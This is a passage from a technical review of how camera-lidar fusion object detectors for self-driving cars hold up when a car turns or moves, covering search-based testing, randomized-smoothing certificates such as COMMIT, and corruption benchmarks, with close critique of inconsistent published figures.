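Huang and colleagues also looked at individual scenes in which a single-sensor detector failed. In one, MonoCon detected the car at headings up to 20 degrees but lost it somewhere beyond that, while CLOCs detected it throughout. They suspect the camera network failed because a puddle on the pavement and some distant trees were similar in colour to the car. In another scene, MonoCon lost a car that had become small in the image. SECOND failed where benches or grass were very close to the car, possibly because their lidar points were hard to separate from the car's.

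These examples fit the idea that the two sensors have different weaknesses, but the explanations are guesses based on looking at the scenes. Huang and colleagues did not test them by removing the bench or repainting the car and running the search again. Their scenes vary enough in colour and surroundings to allow a rough check, but the main results combine them all. The examples also come from cases where a second sensor helped, so they don't help explain how FocalsConv behaves.

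### How far the results can be trusted

Fifty passes out of 62 is 81 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 69 to 89 per cent if the scenes were independent, but all 62 come from the same 15 places, and four of those places account for 40 of the scenes. If each place counted as one observation and a detector passed in 12 of the 15, the interval would widen to about 55 to 93 per cent. The gap between CLOCs with 50 scenes and MVX-Net with 47 is therefore little evidence of a real difference. Sampling error can't explain a gap between 50 and none, but that comparison still covers only one trained version of each detector, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

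The published figures also contain errors. SECOND's confidence result at ±10 degrees is 19.35 per cent in the main paper and 0 in the supplement. MonoCon's IoU result at ±25 degrees is 35.48 per cent in one place and 16.13 in another. One supplementary table has CLOCs improving from 87.10 to 88.71 per cent as the range widens from ±25 to ±30 degrees, which is impossible for a worst-case result. These errors are another reason to ignore small differences between results, though they don't overturn the large ones.

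More seriously, the search may have found weaknesses of these particular training runs rather than of the designs. The perfect scores on the simulated test frames offer little reassurance, because those frames were evidently too easy to separate a weak detector from a strong one. On KITTI's moderately difficult cars, MonoCon has an average precision of 19 per cent, while the other four detectors score between 78 and 86. Average precision combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct, over all confidence cut-offs.

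The distances are ordinary, too. Huang and colleagues measure from the middle of their own vehicle. If they measure to the middle of the car ahead, a distance of 13 metres leaves about 8.5 metres between the bumpers, or one second at 30 kilometres per hour. FocalsConv scores 85 per cent on KITTI, where many cars are much farther away than 13 metres. Its collapse at that distance in the simulator looks more like the result of weak training or very small images than of an attack. The rotation results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a car directly ahead and turned by 25 degrees is less common.

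### Searching for bad positions in real scenes

Testing detectors trained on real recordings avoids the doubts about simulated training. *MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) inserts computer-generated cars into KITTI scenes. The program picks one of 1,674 car models, finds a free stretch of road in the point cloud, and renders the car into the image and the point cloud at the same position and heading. It also removes whatever the new car would hide from each sensor.

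Position, heading and car model can all vary, which gives too many combinations to test them all, so the program uses a guided search. After adding a car to the scene, it runs the detector and computes a score that rises with missed objects, phantom objects and badly placed boxes. Misses and phantoms close to the vehicle count for more. If the score rises, the program keeps the new car and tries to add another, up to three per scene. Otherwise, it tries a different position, up to five times for each car.

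To check that the camera and lidar data were consistent, Gao and colleagues measured how well each inserted car's outline in the image overlapped with the outline projected from its lidar points. The overlap averaged 0.82, compared with 0.01 when they combined two existing tools, one made for cameras and one for lidar. Scenes with such mismatched data are of little use for testing a fusion detector, because no real car produces them.

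The table compares average precision for 3D boxes on ordinary KITTI scenes, on scenes with inserted cars, and on scenes with inserted cars after retraining.

| Detector | Sensors | Ordinary scenes | Inserted cars | Inserted cars, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | both | 89.5 | 75.5 | 80.9 |
| FConv | both | 90.4 | 58.0 | 82.7 |
| CLOCs | both | 89.4 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| SECOND | lidar | 89.1 | 65.8 | 76.4 |

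On ordinary scenes, the four detectors scored within 1.3 points of each other. With the inserted cars, SECOND lost 23 points, less than CLOCs (27) and FConv (32) but more than EPNet (14). Here too, a second sensor helped some designs more than others. CLOCs did better than SECOND on most of Huang and colleagues' tests but slightly worse here. The ranking is only rough, because Gao and colleagues generated a separate set of scenes for each detector, targeting its weak points.

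The losses may also have less to do with where the cars stood than with how they looked. Gao and colleagues retrained the detectors with 200 generated scenes added to the KITTI training set, which raised CLOCs' score from 62.3 to 83.6. When the cars were placed randomly instead of by the guided search, the score still reached 81.5, so most of the benefit came from training on any inserted cars. This could mean that the original training set lacked certain positions, or that the detectors were getting used to rendered cars. Sixteen people judged these scenes the most natural of four kinds, but all four were synthetic.

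MultiTest is less useful on rotation because it treats a car with the wrong heading for the road as an invalid test and tries to avoid generating one. Its results therefore mainly concern where a car is and what else is around it, and it gives no separate figures for heading or distance.

### Crashes caused by the fusion rule

Unlike these searches, *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) follows errors through to the movement of the vehicle, using Openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. Openpilot fuses a camera with radar, not lidar, so the results are not direct evidence about point clouds. They show what can happen when a system uses a hand-written rule to choose between two sensors.

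In Openpilot, the camera and the radar each supply an estimate of the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a default rule selects which estimate to use. Whatever the radar has measured, the rule ignores any vehicle to which the camera network assigns a confidence of 50 per cent or less, unless the car is moving slowly and something is close. Zhong and colleagues also tested a method that tracks objects over time with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for combining noisy measurements.

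Openpilot drove in CARLA among six other vehicles, on a straight local road and on a curved highway. The search could vary each vehicle's type, speed and lane changes, and the weather and light. It began with random scenarios, kept those that came closest to the desired failure, and combined and altered them to produce the next generation. Scenarios scored well if Openpilot collided or nearly did. They also scored well if, in the last 2.5 seconds, the fused estimate was often badly wrong while at least one sensor's estimate was about right. "Badly wrong" meant an error of more than 4 metres in the distance ahead, 1 metre sideways or 2.5 metres per second in speed.

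A crash in such a scenario could still have a cause other than the fusion method. Zhong and colleagues therefore replayed each crash, replacing only the fusion method with an ideal one that always picks the sensor estimate closest to the truth. This is possible only in a simulator. If the crash disappeared, they attributed it to the fusion method. They found more than 150 such crashes. Their search found 23 to 65 per cent more of them than the better of two simpler searches, depending on the road and the fusion method.

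In one example, a car changing lanes hit another car and blocked the road. The radar located it accurately, but the camera network's confidence was 49.9 per cent, just below the cut-off, and Openpilot drove into it. Giving the radar priority would not be a simple fix, because a rule that always follows the nearest radar object could leave the vehicle stuck behind a slow car in the next lane.

The replay also limits which crashes are counted. If neither sensor has a good estimate, even the ideal rule will usually fail to prevent the crash, and Zhong and colleagues then leave that crash out. Their total therefore largely excludes the shared errors that a turned car might cause. Huang and colleagues' search includes shared errors but does not separate them from cases where one sensor was right but the fused result was wrong. Separating them would require the single-sensor detectors' results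 at each failing heading, and the published percentages cover only whole ranges.

Zhong and colleagues then changed the Kalman-filter method to also account for vehicles moving towards the car's lane. When the new version took control shortly before each crash, it prevented 137 of the 182 crashes, including at least half for each combination of road and original method. They did not change the sensors or the networks that process sensor data. But they tested the new version only on crashes that the search had already found, so its effect in other traffic is unknown.

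## Proofs: guaranteed performance under rotation and shifting

The search by Huang and colleagues tested closely spaced headings but not those in between, so it gives only an upper limit on worst-case performance. A proof gives a certified lower bound, a level that performance does not fall below at any heading in the range, including untested ones. The true worst case lies between these two limits, so the closer they are, the more precisely it is known.

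To cover the gaps between tested headings, a proof has to establish a limit on how much the detector's output can change from one to the next. Neural networks have no useful built-in limit, which is why a little well-chosen pixel noise can mislead them. Some verification methods calculate a limit by analyzing the network itself, but according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), most of them can handle only models much smaller than those in practical use, and they depend heavily on each network's design. They are poorly suited to a fusion detector with two networks and a set of matching rules. Huang and colleagues instead modify the detector so that a limit can be derived statistically, regardless of its internal design.

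### Smoothing a detector

The modification is called randomised smoothing, and it is easiest to understand with a classifier that gives an image a single label. The standard version, set out by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and reports the most frequent label.

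The guarantee comes from overlap. If two images differ only slightly, their noisy copies are hard to tell apart, so the classifier cannot give one label to nearly all copies of the first image and another label to most copies of the second. If the winning label's share of the noisy runs is s, that label keeps its majority for every image within a distance

r = σ Φ⁻¹(s)

of the original. Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

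With σ = 0.25 and a share of 90 per cent, r is 0.32. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit allows a single value to change by about a third, or all 16,704 values of a 64-by-87 colour image to change by 0.0025 each. This is far too small to cover a turning car, because if a turn changed just 500 of those values by 0.2 each, the distance would be about 4.5, or 14 times the limit.

Huang and colleagues use median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues proposed for object detection in 2020. It sorts the numerical outputs of the detector's noisy runs and takes the middle one, because one extreme value could greatly change an average. h_q is the output a fraction q of the way up the sorted list, so h_0.5 is the median. A small change to the input can move the median, but only to a value that was already near the middle of the list. The proof bounds how far down the original list the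 new median could lie.

### Why earlier methods do not carry over

Researchers had already adapted smoothing to transformations of a single kind of input. Li, Weber and colleagues introduced transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) for images in 2021, and Chu, Li and Li introduced TPC, a version for point clouds, in 2022. Several of these researchers then worked on COMMIT.

Huang and colleagues explain that TSS-style certificates need a formula for the transformation. A formula can rotate a flat picture or a complete point cloud because each pixel or point moves to a new place. But when a car turns, its side comes into view, and no formula can calculate what the side looks like from an image of the rear.

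The outputs and inputs also make certification difficult. Earlier certificates covered labels or single numbers, but the IoU of a box depends on seven numbers. Standard smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every input value, which makes little sense when some values are brightnesses and others are positions in space.

Certifying the camera and lidar inputs separately would not guarantee performance when both change at once. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) proves that separate certificates do not combine in general. Its counterexample pairs a discrete input, such as text, with a continuous one, such as an image, but two continuous inputs have a similar problem. Suppose a detector's result is safe as long as its whole input changes by no more than one standard deviation of the noise. A camera certificate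 then allows the image to change by one standard deviation while the point cloud stays fixed, and a lidar certificate allows the reverse. A turning car can change both inputs by that amount at once, giving a combined distance of √2, or about 1.41, standard deviations, which neither certificate covers.

### COMMIT's bound on the confidence score

COMMIT adds noise to both inputs in every run, at level σ_x for the image and σ_p for the coordinates of the lidar points. The experiments set both levels to 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting.

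It then splits the large transformation into pieces small enough for smoothing to handle. Huang and colleagues divided the 60-degree rotation range into 600 intervals of 0.1 degrees and the five-metre shifting range into 500 intervals of 1 centimetre. For each interval, they ran the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the data at one endpoint, so a full rotation certificate takes 600,000 runs per scene.

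The proof also depends on how much the inputs can change within an interval. M_x is the largest distance between the image at any heading and the image at the nearest tested heading, and M_p is the same for the point cloud. Since nobody can render every heading, Huang and colleagues measure the distance between the inputs at the two ends of each interval and assume that no two inputs within it are further apart.

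These quantities determine how far down the sorted list to look:

q' = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²))

For every heading z in the range, the smoothed score then satisfies

h_q(T_x(x, z), T_p(p, z)) ≥ min over i of h_q'(T_x(x, α_i), T_p(p, α_i))

where the α_i are the tested headings. In words, the median score at any heading is at least as high as the lowest q' percentile found at the tested ones. The proof rescales the point cloud so that its noise matches the image's, which turns the two inputs into one long list of numbers with equal noise. A known result about smoothing then applies to that list.

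Suppose q = 0.5, both noise levels are 0.25, M_x = 0.1 and M_p = 0.05. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, and the square root is √(0.16 + 0.04), or about 0.45. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, q' is Φ(−0.45), or about 0.33. The median score anywhere in the interval is then no lower than the score a third of the way up the list at the tested heading. With a cut-off of 0.8, the interval passes if that score is 0.84, but the proof fails if it is 0.76, even if the median itself is 0.9.

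More noise makes the bound easier to meet. Doubling both noise levels in this example would raise q' from 0.33 to 0.41, but the detector would then have to find the car in much noisier data.

The number of samples limits what COMMIT can prove. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent across 600 intervals, each interval is allowed a chance of error of 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. To meet that limit, the algorithm has to use a lower score than q' alone would give. In the example, it would use roughly the 270th lowest of the 1,000 scores instead of the 327th.

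As M_x and M_p grow, q' approaches zero, until even the lowest of the 1,000 scores is not a safe lower bound. The bound fails if all 1,000 samples lie above the q' percentile, which has a probability of (1 − q')^1000. Keeping this probability below 0.00008 requires q' to be at least 0.0093, so the square-root term can't exceed about 2.35. With both noise levels at 0.25, √(M_x² + M_p²) has to stay below about 0.59. Above that, COMMIT can't certify the scene, however well the detector performs. Using 100 times as many samples would raise the limit on the square-root term only to about 3.7.

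### From box coordinates to IoU

COMMIT uses the same argument to bound each of the box's seven numbers from below and above. The upper percentile uses the formula for q' with a plus sign in place of the minus, so in the example each number must lie between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of its own list. The lowest and highest bounds over all tested headings give a range for the box's position, size and heading.

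COMMIT then calculates a lower bound on the IoU of any box within those ranges. It divides the smallest possible overlap with the true box, based on the smallest permitted size, by the largest possible union, based on the largest size. The vertical overlap is simple to calculate because all the boxes stand upright. For the overlap on the ground, COMMIT draws one outline around every position and heading the box could have, then subtracts the area of any part of the outline that lies outside the true box from the box's own area.

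This is safe but pessimistic. For example, if a car is 4.5 metres long and the certificate leaves only the box's position along the car uncertain, by 0.3 metres either way, the worst possible box has an IoU of 4.2/4.8, or about 0.88. COMMIT's outline sticks out by 0.3 metres at both ends, and the method subtracts both pieces, although no single box sticks out at both ends. This lowers the bound to 3.9/5.1, or about 0.76. The bound falls to 0.5 when the uncertainty reaches 0.75 metres, half the error that the IoU test allows. Uncertainty in the other six numbers lowers it further.

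### What COMMIT certified

The table gives the main results for the widest ranges. The first number in each cell is the percentage of the 62 scenes in which the smoothed detector passed a search like the one used on the ordinary detectors, and the second is the percentage that COMMIT certified. The cut-offs are again 0.8 for confidence and 0.5 for IoU.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, ±30° | IoU, ±30° | Confidence, 10–15 m | IoU, 10–15 m |
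|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | camera | 80.6 / 75.8 | 3.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 27.4 | 1.6 / 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 / 0 | 54.8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 80.6 / 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0 / 50.0 | 98.4 / 53.2 | 83.9 / 61.3 | 80.6 / 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8.1 / 0 |
| MVX-Net | both | 93.5 / 99.7 | 100 / 0 | 95.2 / 85.5 | 100 / 0 |

CLOCs is the only detector with any certified IoU in these ranges. At ±30 degrees, COMMIT certified its confidence in 31 scenes (50.00 per cent) and its IoU in 33 (53.23 per cent), so between two and 31 scenes have both guarantees. COMMIT certified FocalsConv's confidence in every scene but its IoU in none. Smoothed FocalsConv also misplaced the box in every scene during the search, so the lack of an IoU guarantee isn't just the result of a weak proof.

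For MVX-Net, a certified IoU of zero may well reflect the pessimistic IoU calculation rather than an unsafe smoothed detector. The search found no heading or distance at which the model's smoothed IoU fell below 0.5, yet COMMIT could not certify any scene. Huang and colleagues call their certificates tight in many cases, which is true of most of the confidence results but few of the IoU results.

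Even the successes disappear under a stricter pass mark. In the paper's supplement, every detector's certified IoU under rotation falls to zero by a pass mark of about 0.6, and COMMIT guarantees nothing at 0.7.

### Whether the proofs favour fusion

Huang and colleagues report that fusion improves the certified results for rotation by 25.19 percentage points for confidence and 53.23 for IoU. But their table shows a confidence gain of 24.19 points, from 75.81 per cent for MonoCon to 100 per cent for FocalsConv. The abstract gives the largest gain overall as 48.39 points, which contradicts the 53.23 reported for IoU.

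The comparison is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The gain in confidence comes from FocalsConv and the gain in IoU from CLOCs, so no single fusion detector achieves both. Huang and colleagues also argue that fusion makes detection more robust because FocalsConv beats MonoCon and CLOCs beats SECOND. Comparing MonoCon with CLOCs instead reverses the first result, since COMMIT certified the confidence of MonoCon, which uses only a camera, in 47 scenes at ±30 degrees and the confidence of CLOCs in 31.

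For narrower turns, the lidar-only detector, SECOND, has the best certified IoU results. Up to ±20 degrees, COMMIT certified the IoU of SECOND in all 62 scenes and that of CLOCs in 43. At ±25 degrees, the counts are zero for SECOND and 42 for CLOCs. But SECOND's high counts are doubtful, because a supplementary table covering 15 of the same scenes gives it a certified IoU of zero at ±10 degrees. That table does not state its noise level, and SECOND also scores zero throughout when the noise is 0.5, so the discrepancy could come from a different setting or a mistake.

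### What smoothing costs

All these guarantees apply to the smoothed detector, which can perform worse than the original. At headings up to ±15 degrees, the original CLOCs kept its confidence above 0.8 in all 62 scenes, while the smoothed version did so in 41. Up to ±20 degrees, smoothing reduced the number of such scenes from 62 to 31, but at ±30 degrees it raised the number from 2 to 31. An engineer who expects mostly small turns might prefer the version without a guarantee.

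Such losses usually occur because the underlying network performs poorly on noisy inputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes this problem in image classifiers, along with the standard remedy of adding noise to the training data. Huang and colleagues did train their detectors this way, but the noise is severe. If the point coordinates are in metres, a noise level of 0.25 moves each lidar point by about a quarter of a metre along each axis, which turns the flat rear of a car into a thick cloud of points.

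The best amount of noise differs between detectors. When Huang and colleagues raised the rotation noise from 0.25 to 0.5, the number of scenes with certified confidence at ±30 degrees rose from 31 to 49 for CLOCs and fell from 47 to 19 for MonoCon. They suggest that stronger noise helps most with large turns and with detectors that are already stable.

Smoothing also takes computing time while the vehicle is driving, because each prediction needs around 100 noisy runs, according to Huang and colleagues. With a lidar that sweeps ten times a second, the detector would have to run about 1,000 times a second. The median of 100 runs is only an estimate of the median that the proof covers. About 95 per cent of the time it will lie between the true 40th and 60th percentiles, and this error could matter for a score near the cut-off.

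Faster methods exist for simpler tasks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports cutting certification time nearly tenfold on two image-classification datasets by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network. This method could be hard to apply to detectors such as CLOCs, which discard and match candidate boxes between their networks. It would also require knowledge of the detector's internals, which COMMIT does not need.

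### The assumption about small intervals

The proof assumes that the two ends of an interval differ at least as much as any two headings inside it. This is plausible for smooth changes, but a reflection could appear on a windscreen at 12.05 degrees and not at 12.0 or 12.1. M_x would then be too small and the guarantee would not hold.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to prove, so they tested it on simulated images instead. They picked pairs of headings at random inside small intervals and found that the images at those headings differed less than the images at the two ends of the interval. The images came from six of the 15 places, all with buildings and no pedestrians. By their description, the rotation test used intervals of at most 0.06 degrees, smaller than the certificate's 0.1 degrees. They report no similar test for point clouds, where the assumption is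 harder to accept.

### Measuring the distance between two point clouds

The distance between two images is simple to define because both have the same pixels in the same order, but two lidar sweeps of a moving car may have different numbers of points. COMMIT represents a point cloud as N unordered points with three coordinates each. M_p is a sum over matched coordinates, so it needs a rule for which points correspond and what to do when N changes, but COMMIT does not give one.

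A car that turns or drives away changes both the positions and the number of its lidar points. Other certificates for point clouds treat these changes separately. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) explains that two earlier methods, PointGuard and PointCert, can cover points that an attacker adds or deletes, but not small movements of a fixed number of points. The paper's own method covers such movements.

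The rule for matching points could decide whether COMMIT can certify anything at all. If the calculation matches points pulse by pulse, with coordinates in metres, a pulse near the edge of the car may hit the bodywork at the start of an interval and a wall ten metres behind it at the end. That one point has moved ten metres, while the sampling ceiling allows a total of 0.59. As the car turns from 0 to 30 degrees, its visible width roughly doubles, so its edges must cross many pulses. Under this rule, every scene should therefore contain intervals that COMMIT can't certify.

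Yet Huang and colleagues certified FocalsConv's confidence in all 62 scenes. The most likely explanation is that they measured the distance differently, for example by moving the car's existing points and ignoring pulses that start or stop hitting the car. The guarantee would then cover a simplified point cloud, not what a lidar would record. Checking their code could show how they measured the distance.

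### Results that contradict the proof

One lower bound in the table is higher than the worst case found by the search, which should be impossible. For MVX-Net at ±30 degrees, the certified share is 99.71 per cent, while the smoothed detector passed in only 93.55 per cent of scenes in the search. Both figures rely on random samples, so chance could explain a difference of a few scenes. But 99.71 per cent is not a possible result for 62 scenes, since 61 passes would be 98.39 per cent and 62 would be 100.

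The supplement does not resolve this. It lists the same two figures under a noise level of 0.5, although the main text says the rotation results use 0.25. For 0.25, it gives a certified share of 50.00 per cent and a search result of 3.23 per cent. COMMIT would then have guaranteed 31 scenes, of which at least 29 failed, far more than a 5 per cent chance of error can explain. The certified confidence for MVX-Net under rotation cannot be used until someone recomputes it.

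The 2024 preprint did not include MVX-Net, so these errors first appeared in the later version, and there is no sign of a published correction. The main results for CLOCs and FocalsConv are the same in both versions and do not contradict their own searches. Under shifting, MonoCon's results with and without smoothing are identical to two decimal places for all five ranges and both tests, which would be surprising for a detector working from such noisy images.

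### What the guarantee covers

Even a flawless certificate would apply only to the scenes that Huang and colleagues rendered. It would cover every heading of one car in one place, with the light, background and other cars held fixed. A vehicle on the road can't compute a new certificate for the scene around it, because it can't determine what its sensors would record if the car ahead were facing a different way.

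The certificates for rotation and shifting are also separate. The theorem allows several parameters, but covering heading and distance together at the same spacing would take 300,000 intervals and 300 million detector runs per scene. The limit on the square-root term would fall only slightly, to about 2.16, so the main obstacle is computing time.

*Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. It notes that standard smoothing guarantees robustness against additive changes to the input. COMMIT extends this guarantee to a turning car, but only by measuring the turn as a series of small additive changes, which is why the distance between point clouds matters so much.

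### Other certificates for several inputs

Like COMMIT, *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) certifies models that combine sensors, in this case models that use a camera image and a lidar depth image to label the road surface. The method runs the model on a small random selection of pixels from each image, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote over the results. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most selections will include none of them. The attacker can change those pixels in any way and in both images at once.

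This works against tampering with a few pixels but not against a turned car, which changes too many. Even if the model's votes are unanimous, the theorem requires at least half of the selections to contain no changed pixels. If a turn changes a tenth of the pixels in each image, a selection of six pixels in total has a 53 per cent chance of avoiding them all, but a selection of seven has only 48 per cent, so the model would have to find the road from at most six pixels.

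Later work has mostly concerned text and images. Delattre and colleagues derive a joint certificate for changes to words and pixels, and test it on filters that detect harmful combinations of text and pictures. On their test set, selecting random parts of each input, as MMCert does, certified nothing because the harm lay in the combination. Their theory might suit lidar, with missing returns as the discrete part and moved points as the continuous part, but they tested it only on text with images and on tabular data. Among earlier certificates for several inputs, they describe COMMIT as the one aimed at geometric transformations. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that process text together with images or other media, finds that certifying the whole fusion process "remains challenging" for these models too.

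## Driving datasets: altered objects and misaligned sensors

Researchers can't turn a car in a scene that has already been recorded, so they edit the recordings to test detectors on real data. In a corruption benchmark, they make the same kinds of changes for every detector rather than searching for the ones that a particular detector handles worst.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 27 kinds of change, from snow to missing lidar points, each at five levels of severity. It applied these changes to KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset and tested 24 detectors on the altered data. Three of the changes, rotation, scaling and shearing, alter the objects themselves in both the image and the point cloud.

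### Turning a car in a recording

To rotate an object, Dong and colleagues turn the lidar points inside its ground-truth bounding box about the vertical axis, by less than 2 degrees at the mildest level and by 9 to 10 degrees at the most severe. They turn the box's eight corners by the same angle, calculate where the corners appear in the camera image before and after, and stretch the pixels so that the old corners land on the new ones.

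Scaling works the same way and changes an object's dimensions by 4 to 20 per cent. Shearing slants the object, with coefficients of up to 0.3. At 0.3, one end of a 4.5-metre car can be 1.35 metres higher than the other, a slope of nearly 17 degrees, while its roof shifts forward by almost half a metre. No real car deforms like this, so shearing is not a semantic transformation.

Even for rotation, the edited image and point cloud agree only in outline, and a real turn would produce somewhat different inputs. Stretching the image only rearranges pixels the camera recorded, so it cannot reveal a side of the car that was hidden. When a car directly ahead turns by 10 degrees, its side should make up about 31 per cent of its visible width, but the edited image shows a distorted rear. The lidar points turn as a rigid group, so the newly visible side has no returns, and the gap in the points behind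 the car stays where it was.

### What the detectors lost

The table shows average precision, averaged over the five severity levels. The KITTI figures are for car detection at moderate difficulty, with an IoU threshold of 0.7. The nuScenes figures cover ten object classes.

| Detector | Sensors | Dataset | Unaltered | Rotation | Scaling | Shearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | lidar | KITTI | 81.6 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 41.6 |
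| PV-RCNN | lidar | KITTI | 84.4 | 79.9 | 76.8 | 47.7 |
| ImVoxelNet | camera | KITTI | 11.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| EPNet | both | KITTI | 82.7 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 41.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | KITTI | 85.9 | 77.8 | 69.5 | 45.8 |
| CenterPoint | lidar | nuScenes | 59.3 | 54.7 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| BEVFormer | camera | nuScenes | 41.7 | 34.0 | 17.6 | 24.7 |
| FUTR3D | both | nuScenes | 64.2 | 59.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
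| TransFusion | both | nuScenes | 66.4 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 62.3 |
| BEVFusion | both | nuScenes | 68.5 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |

On KITTI, rotating objects by an average of only about 5 degrees lowered the scores of both fusion detectors by 8.1 points, while the six lidar-only detectors in the study lost between 3.1 and 5.7. The fusion detectors also lost more than the lidar-only detectors on the easy and hard categories of car. The three camera-only detectors had very low scores before rotation and lost roughly three quarters or more of them.

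Dong and colleagues saw a similar pattern for other changes that affect both sensors, such as snow. Fusion was more competitive when only the lidar data was bad, because the image was still accurate. When they added noise to both inputs, FocalsConv did worse than lidar-only detectors. This fits the argument that a second sensor helps less when both share a cause of error. For rotation, though, part of the extra loss of accuracy may come from the stretched images, which a lidar-only detector never receives.

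The nuScenes results do not follow the same pattern. Rotation lowered the fusion detectors' scores by 3.0 to 4.5 points and CenterPoint's by 4.6, while two weaker lidar-only detectors improved slightly. But nuScenes counts a detection as correct if the centre of the box is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane. Its average precision therefore does not measure heading or size, and a detector could miss the rotation entirely without lowering its average precision.

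KITTI's test is not very sensitive to heading either, since a 10-degree error alone still leaves an IoU of about 0.80. The detectors lost so much that they must also have missed some cars, become less confident about others, or misjudged position or size.

These averages are a useful check on the simulated results because they come from real streets and from detectors trained on real recordings. But they are a poor guide to the worst case. An 8-point loss could mean that every turned car became slightly harder to detect, or that a few became impossible to detect. The angles tested also went only up to 10 degrees, and in Huang and colleagues' simulations most of FocalsConv's failures began just beyond that.

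### Moving an object

None of the 27 changes moves a whole car further along the road. The closest change imitates a car moving fast while the sensors record it. Dong and colleagues divide the car's lidar points into three parts, leave the first in place, move the second by half a given distance and the third by the full distance, and blur the car in the camera image. The distance ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, presumably in metres, so a point moves only about 0.2 metres on average.

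This small change lowered detection scores more than rotation did. FocalsConv fell from 85.9 to 49.1 and EPNet from 82.7 to 55.8, while the lidar-only detectors on KITTI lost 28 to 30 points. On nuScenes, BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 51.6. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because a car whose parts have moved by different amounts has no single correct position.

*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) included whole-object shifts, along with rotation, scaling and shearing. The study applied 25 changes at six severities to 7,481 recorded scenes and tested eight detectors. For pedestrians, slight rotations and shifts changed accuracy by less than 1.25 per cent. But all eight detectors use only lidar, so the study offers no evidence about fusion.

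Later fusion benchmarks have mostly altered the sensor data rather than the objects. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies bad weather and other real-world disturbances to nuScenes. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) compares seven fusion detectors with five single-sensor ones under five types of lidar attack and six types of camera attack. Researchers have therefore studied the effect of moving an intact car in a real recording, with both inputs altered to match, much less than the effect of damaging one sensor's data.

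### When the sensors move relative to each other

In much of this literature, "rotation" and "translation" refer to the sensors rather than the objects. A knock can turn the camera slightly relative to the lidar, and a late lidar scan can leave the point cloud lagging behind the image. These errors make the two inputs disagree even though the objects haven't changed, whereas the inputs still agree when a car itself is turned.

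The mechanism is easiest to follow in early-fusion detectors such as MVX-Net, which give each lidar point the image features at the matching pixel. To find that pixel, they rely on what Khan and colleagues call a calibration matrix, which records the position and angle of the camera relative to the lidar. If a point lies a distance X to the side of the camera and Z ahead of it, it falls on the image column

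u = c + fX/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels and c is the central column. If the matrix is wrong by a small angle δ, the column is wrong by about fδ pixels, and the point can receive the features of whatever lies beside the object in the picture, such as another car.

With a focal length of 700 pixels, an error of 1 degree moves every point by about 12 pixels. A car 1.8 metres wide covers 84 pixels at 15 metres, so about a seventh of its width receives the wrong features. At 50 metres the car covers 25 pixels, and the share rises to about half. A pedestrian 0.6 metres wide covers 8 pixels at that distance, so every point on the pedestrian receives features from something else. A small sideways shift of the camera matters much less, since an error of 2 centimetres moves points at 15 metres by less than a pixel.

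Many newer designs, including BEVFusion, first place the features from both sensors on a top-down grid of the road, then combine them cell by cell. On this grid, a 1-degree error displaces the image features by 0.26 metres at 15 metres away and by 0.87 metres at 50 metres away.

The position error caused by a lidar delay depends on the object's speed. If a car crosses the road at 10 metres per second and the lidar data arrives 100 milliseconds late, the points show the car 1 metre behind its current position. At 20 metres away, that is 35 pixels in the image, so more than a fifth of a 4.5-metre car's length receives the wrong features. If the detector takes position from the lidar, the box will also be 1 metre behind, which is enough to fail at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

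The position error would occur even without a camera, because it comes from the age of the lidar data. Computing time has the same effect. According to *FastBEVFusion* (2026), BEVFusion takes 131 milliseconds per frame on an A100, a data-centre processor. The crossing car travels 1.3 metres in that time.

### Measured losses from misalignment

Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of misalignment on the fusion detectors, though KITTI did not give them the timing information needed for delays.

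| Detector | Dataset | Unaltered | Calibration error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | KITTI | 82.7 | 35.1 | – |
| FocalsConv | KITTI | 85.9 | 43.0 | – |
| FUTR3D | nuScenes | 64.2 | 63.8 | 51.4 |
| TransFusion | nuScenes | 66.4 | 66.2 | 43.7 |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes | 68.5 | 68.4 | 49.0 |

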